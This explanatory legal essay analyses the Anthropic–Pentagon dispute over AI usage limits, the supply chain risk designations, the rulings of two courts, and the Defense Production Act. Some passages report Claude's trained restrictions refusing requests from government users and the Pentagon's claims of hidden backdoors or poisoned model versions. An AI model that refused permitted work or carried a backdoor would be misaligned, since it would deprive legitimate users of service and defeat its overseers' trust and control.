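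On March 2, OpenAI published an amendment that goes further, under which the system may not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon agreed that this rules out deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". If Amodei is right that the government may lawfully buy and search such records, this term forbids something the law permits. OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services.

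The amendment has gaps too. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" could exclude from its restrictions information about Americans that turns up during another task. The first sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government might cite to argue that surveillance the law allows is still acceptable.

OpenAI relies on technical and staffing safeguards as well as contract language. Its models run only in the cloud, the company operates its own safety filters, and its cleared staff work alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. The argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its data link, but less so for one that stays connected. The filters may matter more than the contract language, because they can block a request before a dispute arises over what a clause means. OpenAI says it could end the contract if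 the Pentagon broke the terms.

### One search under four sets of terms

The effect of an "any lawful use" term is greatest where Congress has written nothing or wrote before the technology existed.

A Pentagon security office might want to know who has been watching a naval base. It could buy a year of location records, without names, from a data broker, covering every phone in the surrounding city. It could then ask an AI model to find phones that often stop near the base, work out where each one is overnight, match those addresses to property records, and write a profile of each owner. The model could profile thousands of people in an afternoon, while a team of analysts might need months and would probably limit itself to a few suspects.

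If no statute forbids the purchase or the analysis, and no court has held that the Constitution does, the answer depends on the contract.

| Contract term | Does it allow the search? |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" alone | Yes |
| Anthropic's exception, as Amodei described it | Probably not, because the search covers a whole city |
| OpenAI's text of February 28 | Unclear; the office could say that its security purpose constrains the monitoring |
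| OpenAI's text with the March 2 amendment | Probably not, because the office is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data |

The amended contract is harder to apply if the office is looking for one foreign agent and has the model scan everyone's records for a matching travel pattern. The office could say it intends to track only the agent, even though the model has examined the movements of the whole city.

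The example also helps explain how Parnell could call mass surveillance illegal while Amodei said that some of it was legal. If "surveillance" means wiretaps and similar collection that requires a court order, buying records from a broker doesn't count. Anthropic used the word for the result, a detailed picture of many people's lives, however the government obtained the data.

### Terms for every agency

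In June 2026 the White House extended the Pentagon's approach to all national security agencies. The memorandum that replaced Biden's AI limits also told agencies to make sure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This instruction could undercut the safeguards that OpenAI stressed most. A safety filter that refuses a request arguably prevents use, and so does a supplier that ends its contract and switches off the model. OpenAI could reply that the government knowingly accepted the filters when it signed, but the memorandum does not settle the point.

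Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. The instruction also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had a similar dispute over civilian purchases. Its draft clause of March 6, 2026, would have given the government an irrevocable license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have overridden a seller's own safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Companies objected, and on June 17 GSA proposed a new version that limits the license to the purposes and scope of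 each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. GSA took comments until early August. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the clause will bind contractors only if GSA finalizes it.

The retreat suggests that sellers have more bargaining power when many object together than when one company faces the Pentagon alone. It might also affect some military purchases, because the Pentagon's standard-license rule does not cover software it buys through GSA's pre-negotiated schedules, where GSA's terms could matter.

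### Who should set the terms

The Pentagon's case is based on accountability and reliability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Trump's memorandum attributes public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during a battle, whatever its maker thinks of the war. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

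Anthropic argues that declining to sell a product for some purpose is different from making a military decision. Procurement rules partly support this position, since they let sellers keep rights in commercial software. A seller may also know better than the buyer where its product fails. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon was equally free to choose other suppliers and promised to help with the transition if it did. On this view, the problem was the Pentagon's threats to do more than switch suppliers.

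Neither argument shows that a contract is a good place for the limit, since the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI the day after Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's argument about elected officials is also incomplete. Members of Congress are elected too, and under an "any lawful use" term, Pentagon lawyers are usually the first to decide what counts as lawful.

Rozenshtein and others therefore want Congress to set the rules. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI also supports this view, and he noted that lawmakers of both parties have opposed the government's purchases of Americans' data. The spread of "any lawful use" terms would make a statute more effective. If Congress banned the search of the city's phone records, the search would stop being a lawful use under every such contract, and no company would have to renegotiate.

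## The supply chain risk designation of Anthropic in two courts

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final offer, the Pentagon invoked two laws that Congress had written to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. It could instead have ended the contract and bought models elsewhere. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice. A federal trial judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon in September.

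### Two laws against sabotage

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, began as a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in the San Francisco case, quotes a Senate report on the law's purpose. The senators feared that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon open to attack through counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

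Congress passed the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018, the same year it voted to bar agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. One part of the act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gives every agency head a power similar to the Pentagon's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, filed in support of the company, argues that the act favors reducing risks and working with industry over outright bans.

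| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system in order to spy on it or disrupt it | Any person may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, take data from, or otherwise manipulate technology that the agency buys, in order to spy on it or disrupt it |
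| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Required notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To committees of Congress, and to the company, which normally has 30 days to respond before the decision; in urgent cases the agency may act first |
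| What the government may then do | Exclude the company from supplying national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor | Exclude the company from the agency's technology purchases, and direct contractors not to use it as a subcontractor on them |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under the general law on agency decisions | The D.C. Circuit directly |

The Pentagon probably had an easier case under the 2018 law, which covers anyone, not only adversaries, because an American company that openly insists on its contract terms is hard to describe as an adversary. That law also gives the company more opportunity to contest the designation. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. Under § 3252, the target gets no notice, no opportunity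 to respond and very limited court review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

Both laws cover what the government buys, including what it buys through contractors. Suppose a contractor builds mission-planning software for the Air Force with Claude inside it, and also uses Claude to answer questions from its airline customers. Either law could force the contractor to take Claude out of the planning software, but neither gives the Pentagon any say over its use of Claude for the airline customers.

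### The ban, the contractor order and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, before the Pentagon's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", an order that on its face also covered the airline customers.

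Agencies started to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. In an internal message, the State Department told staff, "[p]er POTUS", to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Treasury followed on Monday.

The Pentagon then prepared the legal basis. On Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risks. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

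Hegseth signed the determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael sent the company a message about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, and the two courts soon ruled differently. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's ban, the contractor order and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how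 the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

The second designation therefore stayed in force. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on department work. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges still said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk and what is urgent enough to justify shortened procedures.

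### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on nearly all its claims. She described the government's record as "slim".

The First Amendment protects criticism of the government. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it spoke on a matter of public concern, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government would then lose unless it could prove that it would have taken the same actions even without the speech.

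Lin drew much of the evidence of motive from the government's own words. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memo, Michael listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons for the higher risk. The government answered that it would have reached the same view of Anthropic if the company had quietly refused the contract term. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and recorded no supply chain concern.

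The government had also said in a filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

Courts usually allow the government more latitude when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates the public. Lin thought this did not help the Pentagon, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

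**Due process.** Lin reasoned that because the designation both damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, the government owed the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless there was a real emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, about the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company".

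A hearing might have changed the result, because Michael's main technical claim was wrong. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk of model updates. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon controls when any new version goes into service.

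**Statutory authority.** Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She reasoned that a broader reading would let the secretary exclude any supplier he found too difficult to trust, and Congress's limits on the power would have no effect.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees but did not discuss in them which less intrusive measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government called these errors harmless and pointed out that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin replied that this did not show what Congress would have done if Hegseth had briefed it properly.

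The contractor order was the easiest part of the case because the government conceded that no statute supported it and argued only that the court should not read Hegseth's post literally.

Anthropic cited the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. It lost this claim because Lin found its brief references to procurement statutes and the power of the purse insufficient. She ruled against the ban because it was retaliatory and imposed without due process, not because presidents lack the power to tell agencies which software to avoid. A president who gave notice and had a better reason might be able to issue a similar ban.

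Lin set aside both the § 3252 designation and the contractor order, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the president's ban. She held that nine departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted without legal authority when they cut off Anthropic. She denied the government's request for a seven-day pause. But she did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

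### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. At the argument in May, both had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes his reasons. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once blocked work that government users requested, and the company and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's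 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

Lin's findings answer only part of this concern. Anthropic cannot switch Claude off inside a Pentagon network, but a model can still refuse a request because of how the company trained it. The difference may not matter to an officer who needs an answer during a battle. However, the Pentagon can look for such refusals before it deploys a model. The refusals Lin discussed also occurred at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security customers. A refusal that a company discloses in advance also looks more like a product limitation than sabotage.

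Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. He thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. He found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3. The exclusion had been in effect for three months by then.

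The majority left it to elected leaders and their appointees to weigh the dangers of unrestricted AI against those of restricted AI. It wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she disagreed over the law's definition of a supply chain risk, presumably because she thought Anthropic fell outside it. At the May argument, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

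### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions. Judge Lin struck down the president's ban, the contractor order and a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Neither court can overrule the other, and the government can comply with both rulings.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The Pentagon may not punish a contractor for using Claude elsewhere, and civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic. The contractor in the earlier example would have to remove Claude from the Air Force software but could keep using it for the airline customers. The August victory protected most of Anthropic's business but did not restore its Pentagon work.

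The difference in scope also explains part of the disagreement about motive. It is easier to believe that the Pentagon was reacting to a contract term when a court is reviewing only an exclusion from Pentagon technology purchases than when it is reviewing a ban that reaches the Treasury and the airline customers.

But the reasoning in the two rulings does conflict. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute. Lin concluded that he was punishing the company for its public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was not. Lin also thought that stubbornness about contract terms had nothing to do with sabotage, while Katsas accepted that a supplier's restrictions could create a supply chain risk. The broader wording of § 4713 might justify the disagreement about supply chain risk, but it does not explain the one about Hegseth's motive, because the First Amendment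 applies in the same way under both statutes.

The courts also disagree about notice. Lin read the D.C. Circuit's Hesai decision as requiring a hearing before the government labels a company, unless the government can show a particular need for speed. The D.C. Circuit panel accepted a process in which Anthropic learned of its exclusion as the exclusion took effect. Fighting abroad might count as a need for speed, although the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

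On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and cited the conflict with Lin's ruling as a reason for review. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

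In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal the August decision. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation and the full D.C. Circuit let the panel's decision stand, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to hear the dispute.

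### Executive power under the two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and he never claimed that Congress could not limit his power to exclude suppliers. If he stayed within the statutes' terms, he would be in Jackson's first category, where executive power is strongest. The dispute was therefore mainly about how much power Congress had given him. The government did not try to defend actions he took without a statute, such as the contractor order.

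Lin concluded that Congress gave the Pentagon a narrow power to act against saboteurs. The D.C. Circuit read the newer law as also covering a supplier that openly restricts how the military may use its product. If the panel's decision survives, a company that refuses an "any lawful use" term risks losing its work for other military contractors as well as its own contract. Other agency heads have the same power under § 4713. The threat of designation could make companies less willing to ask for limits, even if the Pentagon rarely designates a supplier.

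Congress could amend the definition of a supply chain risk without waiting for the courts, to exclude restrictions that the supplier discloses in its contract. It could also require the agency to give the company a hearing before every designation, although that would be dangerous if the supplier really were a saboteur.

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those uses mattered in both cases only because Anthropic's contract prohibited them. A final victory for either side would not change whether they are legal. The Pentagon could still buy a model without the restrictions if Anthropic won, and the power to exclude a supplier does not include the power to search Americans' data or launch a weapon.

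## The Defense Production Act and the limits on delegating power

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened Amodei with either a supply chain designation or an order under the Defense Production Act that would make Anthropic adapt Claude for the military, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that under such an order, the military would use the software even if the company didn't agree. Three days after the meeting, Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic from military work.

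The two threats are hard to reconcile, since excluding Anthropic implies that Claude is a danger to military systems, while compelling its cooperation under the Act implies that Claude is essential to them. Hegseth went ahead with the exclusion, so no court had to decide whether the Act could compel Anthropic to cooperate. The threat to use the Act still raises a general problem for limits on military AI. Congress often gives the executive power in very broad words, which an official can later apply to a technology that Congress never considered.

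### Priority and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Its main powers to compel companies are in Title I, and the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* contains the current text.

The act's first power lets the president put defense orders ahead of all others and require any company he finds capable of filling such an order to accept it. An agency marks a contract with a priority rating, and the supplier must schedule that work before its commercial orders. The Pentagon uses two ratings, DO and the higher DX, according to NDIA, a defense industry association. If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve both a bank and the Air Force, a rated order would require it to serve the Air Force first.

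The second power lets the president allocate goods, services and facilities. He decides how and how much to allocate, and may attach whatever conditions he considers "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that the government used this power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminum. He also cites the former military judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used it since. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far it extends.

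The Act places one significant restriction on both powers. The president may not use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without causing civilians serious hardship. An order for the Pentagon's own copy of Claude would probably not require this finding, because it would not control distribution in the civilian market.

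The original Act also let the government requisition property, the power that most closely matches a threat to use software without its owner's consent. But Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. It was one of the seizure powers Truman declined to use in the steel dispute.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force when Hegseth made his threat and remains in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law 90–6 and the House passed it 370–48, and the president signed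 it on September 2 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

Congress has reauthorized the Act at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, but let it lapse for about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts. They can arguably still place rated orders under certain contracts they have already awarded, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

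The Act's expiry date gives Congress unusual leverage. Congress normally has to pass a new law to take back power it has given away, but it can end these powers by letting the Act lapse. A lapse would also remove the routine power to put missile parts ahead of commercial orders, which few members want to lose. After the threat to Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

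A House committee has since voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act for five years and narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the president use the Title I powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens this limit. The Senate had no companion bill as of August. In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a five-year extension of the Act to the House defense bill without any new limits.

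### What the Act could compel Anthropic to do

The Pentagon would have had a strong case under the Defense Production Act if it had asked for Claude on the terms Anthropic offers other customers, only sooner. The Act covers services as well as materials, and agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software. Commerce Department rules reprinted by CustomsMobile generally require companies to accept rated orders and forbid them to charge more or set different terms than they do for comparable orders. But such an order would have gained the Pentagon little, since Anthropic was already willing to sell Claude with its two restrictions.

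The real dispute was whether the government could make Anthropic deliver Claude without usage limits, and the text supports both sides. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could say that its ban on mass domestic surveillance is an established term of sale, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Pentagon could reply that the model is the same with or without the restrictions, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Suppliers also have the right to reject an order only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the executive could try to remove that defense by instruction.

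Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government here, though he treats the point as open. One objection is that "allocate" ordinarily means deciding who gets a limited supply. The Pentagon had access to Claude but objected to a promise about how it would use the model, and removing a promise from a contract fits that meaning poorly.

**Training a new model.** The Pentagon's case would have been weakest if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. The Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and Anthropic is plainly "capable" of the work. However, the power to make a company accept an order exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress wanted defense orders filled first rather than officials designing new products. Baker argues that if Congress had meant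 to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Some agencies have taken the opposite view.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The government would have a better argument against Anthropic, because the Defense Production Act does grant power over companies, while the law the FBI relied on only fills gaps in court procedure. But Anthropic could argue that its training choices are expression, and that the First Amendment protects it from having to build a model with values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled this question.

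The Pentagon might have more success demanding a model that a company has finished but not released. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lets suppliers refuse orders for items they make only for their own use and have not sold in the past two years. That exception would seem to protect an AI company's internal research models, again unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

Because defying the Act can be a crime, a company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a judge to block it. Rozenshtein notes that the threat could work without an order or a lawsuit. Hegseth needed Anthropic to fear losing, and the uncertainty in the statute helped him.

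### The nondelegation doctrine

The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers herein granted" to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine holds that Congress may not give those powers away. A law that lets the president impose whatever conditions he thinks "appropriate" could be challenged under this doctrine, but courts allow Congress to leave a great deal to the executive. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), which concerned a law that let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs, the Supreme Court required only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" for the executive to follow.

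The Court has used the doctrine to strike down only two grants of power to the executive, both in 1935 and both from the same New Deal statute. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, but had not said when he should do so. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, Congress had let him approve "codes of fair competition" that set binding rules on wages, hours and trade practices for whole industries. The Court ruled unanimously for a Brooklyn poultry business convicted of breaking its industry's code, and Justice Benjamin Cardozo, who had dissented in the oil case, called this second grant "delegation running riot".

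Since then the Court has accepted very loose principles. It let regulators license broadcasters in the "public interest", and in *Lichter v. United States* (1948) it let officials recover "excessive profits" from war contractors under a law that at first did not define the term. The Court reasoned in *Lichter* that Congress's war powers include the power to delegate enough authority to make those powers effective.

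*Gundy v. United States* (2019) suggested that this tolerance might end. Congress had let the attorney general decide how a sex offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. Four justices voted to uphold the law, and Justice Samuel Alito cast the deciding fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the Court's approach. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, wanted a stricter test under which Congress must make the policy decisions itself but may let the executive find facts or "fill up the details".

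But when the doctrine returned in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a 6–3 majority kept the old test. The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service, and Congress had set no numerical cap. Justice Elena Kagan found that the statute gave enough guidance because it limits the commission to raising what is "sufficient" for the services and beneficiaries Congress described. Chief Justice John Roberts joined her, although he had joined Gorsuch's dissent six years earlier. A statute on military AI would therefore face a lenient test, even before a court considered its military subject.

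### Delegation in military and foreign affairs

The most quoted argument for broader delegation in foreign affairs comes from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), decided the year after the two New Deal defeats. Congress had authorized President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Prosecutors accused Curtiss-Wright of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The Court upheld the law, and Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress must often allow the president more discretion abroad than at home. He argued that the president has confidential sources of information and that conditions abroad change quickly.

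Sutherland went further and called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, a part of the opinion that critics have attacked ever since. Jackson pointed out in his steel seizure concurrence that Roosevelt had acted with Congress's permission, so the case could not show what a president may do against Congress's will. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher has shown that Sutherland took "sole organ" out of context from John Marshall's 1800 speech in the House. Marshall was defending President John Adams for carrying out an extradition treaty, not for making policy alone. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to adopt Sutherland's broadest language.

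*Loving v. United States* (1996) offers a narrower and more convincing reason. Dwight Loving, an Army private, murdered two taxi drivers in Texas, and a court-martial sentenced him to death. Congress had authorized the death penalty for murder by service members, but President Ronald Reagan had set the aggravating factors that decided which murderers could receive it. Loving argued that only Congress could make that choice. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress need not give much guidance when it delegates power to someone who already has authority over the subject. As commander in chief, the president is already partly responsible for military discipline.

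Even Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* allowed for this kind of delegation, because he accepted that Congress may give the executive wide discretion over matters already within executive power. Justices disagree about how many matters that includes. In the 2026 tariff case, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the nondelegation doctrine does not prevent Congress from delegating many of its powers over foreign commerce, and Gorsuch replied that this would let Congress permanently give the president much of its constitutional role.

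The reasoning in *Loving* clearly covers rules for how soldiers operate weapons. But it is a poor fit for a law that lets the Pentagon decide how much data on Americans an AI model may analyze, because the president's command of the army gives him little independent authority over civilians at home.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff decision

Courts can also limit delegated power by reading a statute narrowly instead of striking it down. Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an environmental rule meant to shift electricity generation away from coal.

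The most relevant recent case is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Court decided on February 20, 2026, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The Court held 6–3 that the law does not authorize tariffs. Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that no earlier president had found a tariff power in this law.

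Roberts rejected the government's argument that courts should read emergency statutes generously. He noted that a president can declare an emergency on his own and that Congress would need a veto-proof majority to stop him, so a loosely read emergency law could transfer power to the president almost permanently. He also refused to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. But only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined these parts of his opinion. Kagan and two other justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and said they did not need the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

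This division makes it hard to predict how the doctrine would affect the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein thinks it would count against an order to retrain Claude, since the government would be basing its claim to a large power on ambiguous words, but he concedes that Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy. The Pentagon would call its order a matter of national security, and the three dissenters might well agree that the doctrine does not apply. Anthropic would be safer following Kagan's approach and arguing that "allocate" does not ordinarily mean "redesign".

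### The June 2026 export-control order

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used a different delegated power, export controls, on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from the market. The models returned on July 1. An executive order that month had described the government's early access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

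The Commerce Department's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive restrict exports of sensitive technology to protect national security. A nondelegation challenge would probably fail, because Congress stated its purposes at length and the subject is close to the one in *Curtiss-Wright*. A stronger argument is that a power over exports does not include a power to license AI models for sale at home. *Learning Resources* supports that argument, but a company whose models are available again after nineteen days has little reason to spend years testing it in court.

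### A statute requiring "appropriate" human judgment

One proposal for the 2027 defense bill would, roughly, require the secretary of defense to ensure that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. A nondelegation challenge to such a law would almost certainly fail. "Appropriate" is no vaguer than "excessive profits" or the "public interest", and the law would state its purpose, to keep people responsible for lethal decisions. The secretary also acts under a president who already commands the forces, as in *Loving*. Finally, the law would mostly govern the military's own conduct, while the main concern in the 1935 cases was restrictions on private citizens.

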